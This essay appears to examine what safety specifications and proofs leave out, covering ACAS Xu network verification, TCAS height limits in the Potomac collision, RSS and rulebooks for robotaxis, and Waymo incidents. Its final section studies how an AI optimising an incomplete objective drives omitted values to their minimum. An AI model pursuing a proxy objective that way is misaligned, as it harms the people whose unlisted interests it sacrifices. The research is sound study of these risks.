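Each network contains 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If we knew which units were passing numbers on, the network would reduce to linear equations, which the simplex method handles well. But 300 units with two settings each give 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, postpones choosing the settings. It searches for an input that breaks a given property, temporarily allowing values that violate the units' rule and correcting them one unit at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one for each setting of a unit, only after correcting that unit five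 times. If the search rules out every case, no input breaks the property.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated option | 36 | Proved for 1, failed for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 |
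| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11 |
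| 9. Intruder near, after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

Excluding timeouts, the hours add up to about ten days. Reluplex proved all four properties that guard against missing a threat (3, 4, 5 and 9). Every failure and timeout came from the other six, which guard against needless turns. This is partly because the threat properties cover small regions. Property 3, for example, applies only to intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and almost directly ahead, while property 7 covers nearly every encounter the network can represent.

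Katz and colleagues responded to the two failures in opposite ways. For property 2, they used Reluplex to find that a network could rate "clear of conflict" as its worst option even when a slow intruder was more than ten miles away. They accepted this because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their last advisory. In effect, they decided the rule was wrong. For property 8, the network's answer differed from the table's, and they planned to retrain the network. The table was the standard of correctness, so failing to account for something the table also leaves out cannot count as an error in the network.

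Reluplex also rounds its arithmetic for speed, with safeguards that keep the error small but do not guarantee sound proofs. Each of the ten properties connects a situation at one moment to the advisory for that moment, so none states that the aircraft will miss each other. Proving that a series of advisories prevents a collision requires a model of how both aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for later.

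In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) assumed perfect sensors, instant and ideal turns, and an intruder that flies straight. Even under these generous assumptions, they found the system unsafe. Other researchers have proved that whole encounters end safely for open-source versions called HCAS and VCAS. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reviews those proofs and develops a hybrid that combines a compressed network with a lookup table whose correctness engineers can prove. The paper also matches the evidence to the objectives of AS6983, a forthcoming aviation standard. The original 45 networks remain a benchmark for new verification methods, as in *MUC-G4* (2025). *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

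Proofs now cover whole encounters as well as single advisories. They still concern collisions and turns, because the score table was about those.

### The price of an alert

The scores in the table are based on penalties that the designers assign to each bad outcome. They model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the situation with known probabilities. An algorithm then works backwards from the end of the encounter to find the advisory with the lowest expected penalty at every point. The most important outcome is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass dangerously close. Alerts are also penalized, because a system that ordered a turn whenever another aircraft came into range would constantly disrupt traffic.

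For a single decision, the trade-off fits on one line. Let C be the cost of a near collision and λ the cost of an alert, and suppose that alerting lowers the chance of a near collision from p₀ to p₁. Alerting is worthwhile if

p₀ − p₁ > λ / C.

If a designer considers one near collision as bad as a thousand alerts, the system will alert whenever doing so lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one in a thousand. If the designer sets the ratio at a hundred alerts instead, the system will stay silent when an alert would lower that probability by one in two hundred. Choosing this ratio is commensuration, and no proof about the networks tests whether the ratio is right.

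Julian and colleagues do not give the two weights, but their simulations show what happens when the balance shifts. The table alerted in 67% of ten million simulated encounters, with 1.47 near collisions per 10,000. Their first set of 45 networks alerted in only 57%, with 1.85 near collisions per 10,000. One cause of this unintended change was that training had widened the gaps between scores. Designers tune the table with extra penalties just before use, for instance to stop a strong turn from ending too early, and the wider gaps reduced the effect of these penalties on the networks' advisories. After two corrections to the training, the networks alerted in 65% of encounters, with 1.45 near collisions per 10,000.

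Much of the pressure to reduce alerts comes from experience with TCAS, the older system that airliners carry. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that TCAS frequently issues instructions when pilots are keeping apart by eye, because its logic does not allow for the smaller distances that are normal then, and that pilots and controllers often regard these alerts as a nuisance. One aim of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, was to reduce them.

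Designers can turn pilots' complaints into penalties in the system's scores. Pilots dislike needless alerts, so each alert carries a penalty, and a reversed turn can carry another. The designers also found that the table often declared an encounter clear and then alerted again before the threat was over. They revised the scores and began to measure these split advisories. The system already included the previous advisory as a variable but had no harm category for split advisories. Julian and colleagues do not say whose complaints led to a penalty or who decided its size.

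Better logic can also ease the trade-off between safety and alerts. In simulations by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the airliner version of ACAS X improved safety by 20% and cut alerts by 65%.

The calculation has no such way to account for people on the ground. None of the seven variables gives the encounter's geographic location or the drone's height above the ground, so a strong left turn over a hospital at night gets the same scores as the same turn over open sea. The networks cannot register noise, a camera passing over someone's garden or a disturbed colony of nesting birds. A designer could penalize all turns more heavily, but that would discourage turns over the sea just as much, and forbidding the outer cover of the noise would forbid every turn.

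### Bias and values in design

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published an analysis of bias in computer systems that gave critics of such choices terms to use. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. This definition excludes recurring errors that have no unfair outcome, as well as isolated unfair outcomes.

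Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes. Technical bias comes from technical constraints or decisions. Emergent bias arises when people use a system in a particular context. They wanted systems to be judged on freedom from bias as well as on reliability, accuracy and efficiency.

Later work extended the argument from bias to values in general. Brey (1998) observed that computer ethics tends to take a system's design for granted and ask only how people should use or regulate the system. Value Sensitive Design, a method that grew out of the same concerns, addresses values during design. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* says that designers repeat conceptual, empirical and technical investigations to deliberately build in the values they want.

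Much of this applies to ACAS Xu. The ratio of λ to C is a value judgement that accounts for pilots and controllers, whose objections already have influence in aviation. Technical constraints then changed the balance. Engineers compressed the table to fit old computers, and as a result the first networks allowed more near collisions.

The weights express values, but this does not by itself make them unfair, and it is harder to show that they are biased in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense. Avoidance turns are brief, and nothing in the scores steers them towards any group of residents. If conflicts clustered over the same few neighbourhoods, the residents might have grounds to claim bias, but they would need flight records to show it, because the pattern would not appear in the networks' variables.

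### The case for leaving noise out

An engineer could argue that leaving noise out was right. In slides for a board meeting, the NTSB (2026) described collision avoidance as a last resort for when other safety barriers have failed. The system has one second between advisories. Few residents would want a drone to stay on course towards another aircraft to spare them noise at night, and falling wreckage would harm them far more than the sound of a turn. Noise would therefore deserve so little weight that it would hardly ever change an advisory, but including it would still require another variable. The table, with 120 million grid points, was already too big to use on an aircraft, and a variable with ten categories of ground would make it ten times larger.

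The designers' choice to focus on midair collisions has strong public backing. Between 1967 and 1987, the NTSB made 116 recommendations for reducing the danger of such collisions. In 1986 an airliner and a small plane collided near Cerritos, California, killing 82 people, and in 1989 the FAA required TCAS on large airliners. The system ignores noise, but other authorities handle it under separate rules. They can hold hearings and move a flight path, whereas a collision avoidance system can only turn one aircraft for a few seconds.

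This reply seems right for noise, but it depends on the system registering the agreed harm wherever that harm can occur, and on other bodies dealing with whatever the system leaves out. The midair collision near Washington on 29 January 2025 undermined both assumptions.

### Below 900 feet

That evening, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River with PSA Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

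The jet carried TCAS, which gives two kinds of warning. A traffic advisory alerts the pilots to a nearby aircraft. A resolution advisory is an instruction for avoiding it, such as to climb. PSA trained its crews to follow these instructions promptly, even if a controller had told them otherwise. But TCAS blocks resolution advisories when an aircraft is descending below 900 feet above the ground, or climbing below 1,100 feet. The jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" nineteen seconds before the collision and got no instruction to climb or descend.

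The NTSB attributes these limits to nuisance alerts and to the technology of the time. Under the original settings, aircraft waiting to take off had triggered resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Some newer transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground or in the air, which offers another way to reduce such alerts, but nobody adjusted the heights.

The NTSB concluded that TCAS had operated as designed, and that its activation criteria and height limits had made it ineffective. The crew would probably have followed a resolution advisory, which might have prevented the collision. TCAS had every variable it needed, because it was tracking the helicopter and had the jet's height from its radar altimeter. But it was designed not to apply the collision threshold for a resolution advisory below 900 feet, so a verifier that checked TCAS against its specification would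 have found nothing wrong. The case resembles emergent bias, though without the discrimination. Designers chose this setting with parked aircraft in mind, and it had a different effect at an airport where helicopters flew close to the approach path.

In simulations of the accident, ACAS Xa, the newer airliner system based on ACAS X, gave a traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier than TCAS but no resolution advisory, because it has the same height limits for resolution advisories as TCAS. When the simulations allowed resolution advisories down to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. That figure is for a single encounter, but a lower limit would apply to every landing, including those where an instruction to climb would be a mistake. The NTSB has asked the FAA to evaluate whether lower limits are feasible, and to require them if they prove safe.

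The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to review such routes regularly, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to keep their aircraft apart by sight. The NTSB lists the limits of the alerting systems only as a contributing factor.

There had been many warnings. From October 2021 to December 2024, airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. Between June 2022 and May 2025, an FAA system for detecting risky events produced 874 preliminary reports for the area. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near mid-air collisions, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls. The NTSB also found no evidence that the airport's control tower was doing the required annual reviews of helicopter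 route charts.

The investigation gives some support to the case for explicit models. Because the 900-foot limit was a written rule, investigators could identify it, test a different value and recommend a change. But the rule had stayed in place after newer transponders weakened the reason for it, and the recommendation came only after 67 people had died.

The accident also shows a danger in suppressing alerts when a pilot reports having the other aircraft in sight. A designer might add a variable for whether a pilot has the other aircraft in sight, and suppress the alert if so, because many nuisance alerts occur when pilots are keeping their aircraft apart by eye. The helicopter's instructor pilot had reported the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, but the NTSB concluded that he had probably identified the wrong aircraft. A variable based on his report would have had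 the wrong value, and the system might have suppressed a warning that both crews needed.

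## Self-driving cars and the harms that are not crashes

Formal proofs about driving depend on a car being able to stop on the road to avoid a collision. But a stopped car can still do harm, for example by blocking a fire engine's way. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, one of the best-known specifications for self-driving cars, has no variable that could represent this harm. Rulebooks, a more flexible kind of specification, can represent it if someone writes the rule.

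### Safety as never being at fault

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, defines safety as never causing a collision (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*). It cannot promise that a car will never be in an accident, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot stop a neighbour from hitting it. RSS bases its definition on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

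They reduce this duty to five common-sense rules, which they then express mathematically. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take right of way that others have not given. The driver should also be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident whenever that is possible without causing another.

For the first rule, the question is how much space a car must leave behind the one in front. The worst case that the rear car has to allow for is that the front car suddenly brakes at some maximum rate B. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may even speed up during that time, at a rate of up to a. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b. If the rear car's speed is v₁ and the front car's is v₂, the minimum safe distance is

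d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B),

or zero if this comes out negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 second, then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². Before it starts to brake, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

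If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must start braking within ρ seconds and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off while the gap is too small. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions works by induction, showing that no collision can happen between one safe moment and the next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to sideways movement and prove that, on a road whose lanes share the same shape, no collisions would happen if every car followed the rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, of the part about movement along a lane, and a way to turn the proved model into code without losing the guarantee.

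The result depends heavily on B. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the last term would be zero and the gap would grow to 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally on that assumption, and want regulators to settle on reasonable values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. The parameters therefore contain a value judgement, as do the alert penalties in aircraft collision avoidance.

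One of the three goals Mobileye's researchers set for RSS is that it should be useful, and they warn that an overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and hold them up. They use this goal to choose definitions and parameters, but the safety proof does not cover it. A car that brakes gently to a halt and stays there for an hour keeps a safe distance from the car in front throughout.

RSS calculates the safe distance from only the two speeds and the four parameters, then compares it with the actual gap. The wider model adds sideways position and speed, the shape of the road and which route has priority, and aims to handle pedestrians and blocked views. It has no variable that distinguishes a fire engine on its way to a fire from a van of the same size on its way to a warehouse. Priority does not distinguish them because it belongs to the route, not the vehicle using it.

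### Ranking rules without pricing them

Dalrymple and colleagues name a different specification, the rulebook, in their driving example for guaranteed safe AI. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed rulebooks for the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, 2019).

A rule in a rulebook gives every possible outcome a number. Zero means the outcome complies with the rule, and a larger number means a worse violation. For a speed limit, the number could be how long the car exceeds the limit. For a rule against hurting people, it could be the kinetic energy the car transfers to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone will at least slow down as much as possible.

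An outcome here is a whole course of events, including the path of every other road user, so a rule can in principle refer to a fire engine's journey. Engineers can express a delay to the fire engine without adding a variable, but they still have to write a rule that counts the delay as a harm.

The rulebook ranks rules by priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. No amount of lower-ranked violations can outweigh a difference in a higher-ranked rule, so nobody has to state how many crossed lines equal one collision.

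The resulting ordering of outcomes is a *pre-order*. Every outcome is at least as good as itself, and if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. But a pre-order can leave two outcomes unranked relative to each other. Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a regulator can fix the priorities that matter and leave the rest to manufacturers. The car's planning software needs a complete order, however, so developers have to fill the gaps before the car can drive.

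Ranking harms avoids having to assign them weights, but it can be harsher than weighting them. RSS can be written as a simple rulebook that puts avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault above avoiding collisions that someone else causes. Censi and colleagues tested this with a car travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appeared in its planner's model of the road, about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would have hit the other vehicle more slowly. When fault came first, the car stayed in its lane and chose the faster collision, with a vehicle that was driving the wrong way. A weighted rule could have limited how much extra collision speed the car would accept to avoid being at fault, but this ranking set no limit.

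Censi and colleagues allow three operations on a rulebook:

- *Priority refinement* ranks two rules that had no ranking between them.
- *Aggregation* merges two rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding their scores with weights.
- *Augmentation* adds a new rule below all the others.

The paper proves that each operation preserves every strict preference in the old rulebook. If the old rulebook ranked stopping above swerving in some situation, the new one will too. This guarantee does not cover adding a rule anywhere except at the bottom, which the paper calls "potentially destructive".

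### A fire engine behind a robotaxi

Suppose a robotaxi has stopped in a narrow street, and a fire engine comes up behind it. The car can stay in its lane and delay the fire engine for 240 seconds, or cross a solid line for 5 seconds to let it pass. The other lane is empty, so neither choice leads to a collision.

| Rules, highest priority first | Choice |
|---|---|
| Collisions; solid lines | Stay in lane |
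| Collisions; blocking emergency vehicles; solid lines | Cross the line |
| Collisions; then blocking and solid lines, with no ranking between them | No preference |
| Collisions; solid lines; blocking emergency vehicles | Stay in lane |

Staying put and crossing the line both score zero on collisions. Crossing breaks the line rule, while staying breaks no rule until someone writes one against blocking. The car therefore stays where it is, and would do so even if the delay were four hours, because delay is not one of the harm categories.

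When the blocking rule ranks above the line rule, the car crosses the line because staying would violate the blocking rule more than crossing would.

If the two rules are not ranked against each other, neither choice is at least as good as the other, because crossing is worse under the line rule, staying is worse under the blocking rule, and no higher-ranked rule decides between them. The developer's tie-break then decides, and a proof that the car obeys the rulebook would be valid either way. A regulator who added the blocking rule without ranking it might believe that fire engines now had some protection, when in this situation they have none.

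The last row shows the result of augmentation. The new rule has the lowest priority, so the car still blocks the fire engine. The rule can only break ties, as it would by making the car choose the less obstructive of two equally lawful places to stop. Adding a harm without changing any earlier decision means that the existing harms take priority whenever they conflict with it.

Protecting the fire engine therefore means reversing a decision made under the old rulebook. I think this is a strength of the method, because the engineers can list which choices change and a regulator can ask why. With a single score made of dozens of weights, it would be much harder to find out which choices a new weight had changed.

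If blocking and line-crossing have equal rank, the developer can add their scores with weights, which lets the car trade one against the other. Crossing the line for 5 seconds avoids 240 seconds of delay, so the car crosses as long as one second over the line counts for less than 48 seconds of delay. The weights make these two rules commensurable, but only with each other.

In one example, Censi and colleagues rank a rule called "blockage" highest of four rules, but it applies when an obstacle blocks the robotaxi's path, not when the robotaxi blocks someone else. The example is deliberately simplified. The company's software had about 15 rules at the time, and the researchers estimated that Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. A full set based on traffic law would presumably require a car to give way to a fire engine, but it is less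 clear that it would cover a car that has stopped because it doesn't know what to do. Censi and colleagues also say that national or global regulation should set the priorities concerning safety and liability after an informed public debate, rather than leaving them to engineers.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports the company's explanation that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally send a remote worker a request to confirm before they proceed. Waymo said the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but so many sent requests at once that the replies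 came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

At 5:46 that evening, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was keeping a fire truck from reaching an active fire on Grant Avenue. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes the messages, in which he also reported stranded cars from Chinatown to the Inner Sunset. Waymo paused its service at about 6:00.

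The San Francisco Fire Department had already objected repeatedly to driverless cars entering emergency zones and affecting its work, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. At a public hearing in March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, said that police had helped to move Waymos at at least four junctions during the power cut, and that one of her staff had spent nearly an hour on hold to the company. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports her testimony and an incident in Austin, Texas, the day before the hearing, when a Waymo froze across a street and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. The ambulance driver had to reverse and find another route. Waymo replied that first responders had asked for a way to move its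 cars, and that it did not want this to become the default way of moving them.

Self-driving cars can block streets without any of them malfunctioning. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. On an ordinary day, five cars a minute request help, and none waits long. During a power cut, 30 cars a minute request help, so the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes. Every car has kept its distance from the others and requested help before acting in an uncertain situation. A proof that one car behaves safely would hold for all 300, even though they were blocking the streets.

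Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) address this kind of accident in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They draw on systems safety, the study of how accidents arise from interactions among machines, people and organisations, and stress that an accident can happen even though no component has failed. In their view, neither verification (checking that a system meets its specification) nor validation (checking that it is the right system for its purpose) generally shows how the parts will behave together in real use.

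One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX-8. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker aircraft was enough evidence for using it in the new airliner. Boeing did not tell pilots about important differences in the airliner's version, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Waymo's confirmation requests had also worked in an earlier setting, when the company established the procedure during early deployment, but by the time of the power cut it had more than 2,500 cars.

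Kroll and colleagues also warn against estimating the risk of a large failure by multiplying the small probabilities of its parts. That calculation is sound only if the parts fail independently. On a normal day, one car's need for help is mostly independent of another's, but when the traffic lights go out across a third of a city, thousands of crossings become difficult for the same reason.

*What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) argues that a vehicle validated under certain conditions must keep checking whether they still hold and, if they don't, work out what that means for safety. Working out what it meant for safety was the hard part in San Francisco. A natural response for a car outside its familiar conditions is to stop and ask, and the cautious backup that Ammann recommends for guaranteed safe AI might well do the same, but stopping is a safe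 fallback only if blocking the road does no serious harm.

Analysing the whole city rather than one car helps, but it still requires a list of harms. Systems safety starts from a set of defined losses and looks for ways the system could cause them. If delay to the fire service isn't among those losses, an analyst could study the cars, the remote workers and the company's incentives in detail and still not count that delay. But an analyst who includes the fire service in the diagram is more likely to ask what would delay it.

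### Passing a stopped school bus

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo. The report said the car had stopped beside such a bus, then driven around the front of it while pupils were getting off. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo's reply that the lights and stop arm were not visible from the car's angle, and that the car had driven slowly and kept "a safe distance from children".

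Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) would require a car to keep a safe distance when passing a stopped school bus. The traffic rule is stricter because it forbids passing the bus at any distance. It rules out some safe passes along with the dangerous ones, so a driver does not have to predict what a child will do.

Waymo changed its software and announced a voluntary recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December, but the violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had recorded 23 violations by late January 2026, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The evidence from Austin came from video cameras mounted on the buses. Without them, the district would have had no comparable count, and a regulator checking the fix would have depended much more on Waymo.

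In November 2026, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

One incident shows how a self-driving car can break a rule it is designed to follow. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for an Austin school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from the NTSB's preliminary findings and adds that six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus.

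The car had a category for the offence and a variable for whether the signals were active, but the variable was set to the wrong value. A verifier that assumed the answers it received were true could have certified the car's decision. The person in the system made the mistake, as the helicopter pilot probably did over the Potomac. This does not show that human drivers would have done better, since five other vehicles also went past.

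### Which harms a crash rate can show

Operators often answer criticism by comparing their cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers, ideally on similar roads. Unlike proofs about RSS, this comparison can measure how often cars crash when sensors, software and other drivers behave as they really do.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that mileage could establish safety even for crashes. If an event has probability p per hour of driving, a test of 1/p hours has at least about a 13% chance of including no such event. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, and wanted self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. At 30 miles per hour, testing for that level of safety would take 30 billion miles, and the test would have to start again after any change to the software. The argument is much weaker for minor crashes, which happen often enough to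 be counted.

Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers in single events. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran into the road near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. According to Blad, Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that its peer-reviewed model estimated an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Since kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, the rulebook measure of harm for Waymo's car would be less than a fifth of that for the human driver.

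This is a real benefit if the model is right. But the comparison starts from "this same situation", so the imagined human driver is also approaching at 17 mph. With other children, a crossing guard and a double-parked car nearby, a careful driver might already have slowed down. NHTSA's investigation includes how the car is meant to behave near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, which this comparison holds fixed.

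A crash rate would include the incident with the child in Santa Monica, but not those with the fire truck on Grant Avenue or the ambulance in Austin, because nobody hit anything. It would also leave out the school bus violations, since Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A stranded robotaxi adds no crashes or miles, so a fleet could block every junction in a city without raising its crash rate. If someone died in a burning building because the fire engine was late, the death would be counted in the fire statistics and not in the crash rate.

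If robotaxis prevent many serious injuries, a city might still reasonably accept occasional delays to emergency vehicles while the operators improve. To weigh the two, it would need to know how many minutes robotaxis delay emergency vehicles and how many minutes human drivers delay them in the same traffic. Human drivers also double-park and freeze when they hear a siren, and without a count of those delays nobody can say whether robotaxis are worse.

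### Where people added the missing harm

Officials have begun to require some of the missing measurements. A 2024 law directed California's Department of Motor Vehicles to create a way to enforce traffic rules against driverless cars, and the department published new regulations in April 2026. They require companies to report vehicle immobilisations as well as collisions and hard braking, according to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026). Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist, told the site that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company, but that a record of violations would let the department act on patterns.

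The same regulations let police issue notices of violations to the companies and require the companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. An official can also order driverless cars to leave an area within two minutes. This order makes up for the missing variable because someone who knows about a fire draws a boundary on a map, so the car does not need to recognise the fire or predict the fire engine's route. The order also excludes harmless journeys, as any outer cover does, but only in one area and for a short time.

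A geofence, or virtual boundary, works only if someone draws it in the right place and the cars can move. On 4 July 2026, three days after the rules took effect, more than 100,000 people gathered for fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront. The city had planned a geofence to manage the traffic. Robotaxis still stalled, some reportedly with flat batteries, and tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of them, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

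After the power cut, Waymo said it was updating its cars' software to recognise outages better and follow emergency traffic rules, and that it would expand its training for firefighters and police. The company had an obvious interest in making these changes, but it was responding to a complaint from outside the company.

*California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the penalty set by state legislators applies only when a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes. The maximum fine is $10,000, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The 240-second delay in the fire engine example would fall far short of the threshold, as would the delay to an ambulance that reverses and takes another street. The threshold therefore has almost no effect in most emergencies, where a few minutes matter. The law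 still registers the worst cases, and the department's two-minute orders cover some of the shorter ones.

The US Department of Transportation changed the harm category. In July 2026 it told developers that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public", as quoted in Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Under that description, a car that has never hit anyone can still be unsafe. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that a bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would go further and set national standards.

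Adding one cause of obstruction at a time leaves others out. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November 2026, after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Software that recognises a power cut does not help cars in a flood. After the power cut, Koopman had said that regulators should require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, which would add a third cause.

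Lurie's letter to the state after the July fireworks took a different approach, asking among other things for a requirement that companies keep disabled vehicles from blocking travel lanes. An engineer could express that requirement with a variable for how long a stationary car has occupied a lane. The variable would register the obstruction whether the cause was darkness, a crowd, a flood or something nobody had listed.

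## Experiments with penalties for harms nobody listed

A rule against blocking traffic lanes applies even when nobody foresaw the cause of the blockage, but someone still has to know that a blocked lane is a harm. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups of AI researchers tried to remove the need for even that knowledge. They gave a system a task and penalised it for disturbing anything else. They did this partly because they worried that a harm missing from a system's objective tends to grow as the system gets better at its task.

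### Ten units and two things worth having

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this happens. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot an objective that rewards more of some attributes and leaves out at least one.

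If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could still score higher by taking a little more from an omitted attribute and putting it into a named one, so it would not have finished.

That outcome may be harmless. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is not. Choose any level of utility u, however low. Pursuing any fixed, incomplete objective will eventually push the person's utility down to u or below if:

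1. for every level of utility, the states that are both possible and worth at least that much form a compact set, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level; and
2. at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor, where "low enough" depends on u and on the objective.

The first condition is also necessary. When it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete objective that the robot pursues to the limit while the person's utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

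Suppose 10 units are split between two attributes, a and b, and the person's utility is ln a + ln b, so each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility than the one before. The robot's objective includes only a.

| a | b | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.3 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.6 |

In the last two rows, the robot gains 0.09 units of a and then 0.009, while the person loses about 2.3 each time. Utility has no lower limit as b approaches zero.

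Both conditions matter. If b could not fall below 1, the robot would stop at a = 9 and b = 1, with a utility of 2.2. That would be an improvement for someone who started with one unit of each and a utility of 0. If utility were a + b, every split of the full 10 units would give a utility of 10, so moving units from b to a would not lower it.

Designers often leave attributes out of an objective because they are hard to measure. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a content recommender care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. They can measure revenue easily but well-being hardly at all, so their objective names only revenue and engagement quality. The recommender first improves the overall outcome, then makes it worse than it was at the start. The same happens when the objective names any other pair of the four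 attributes.

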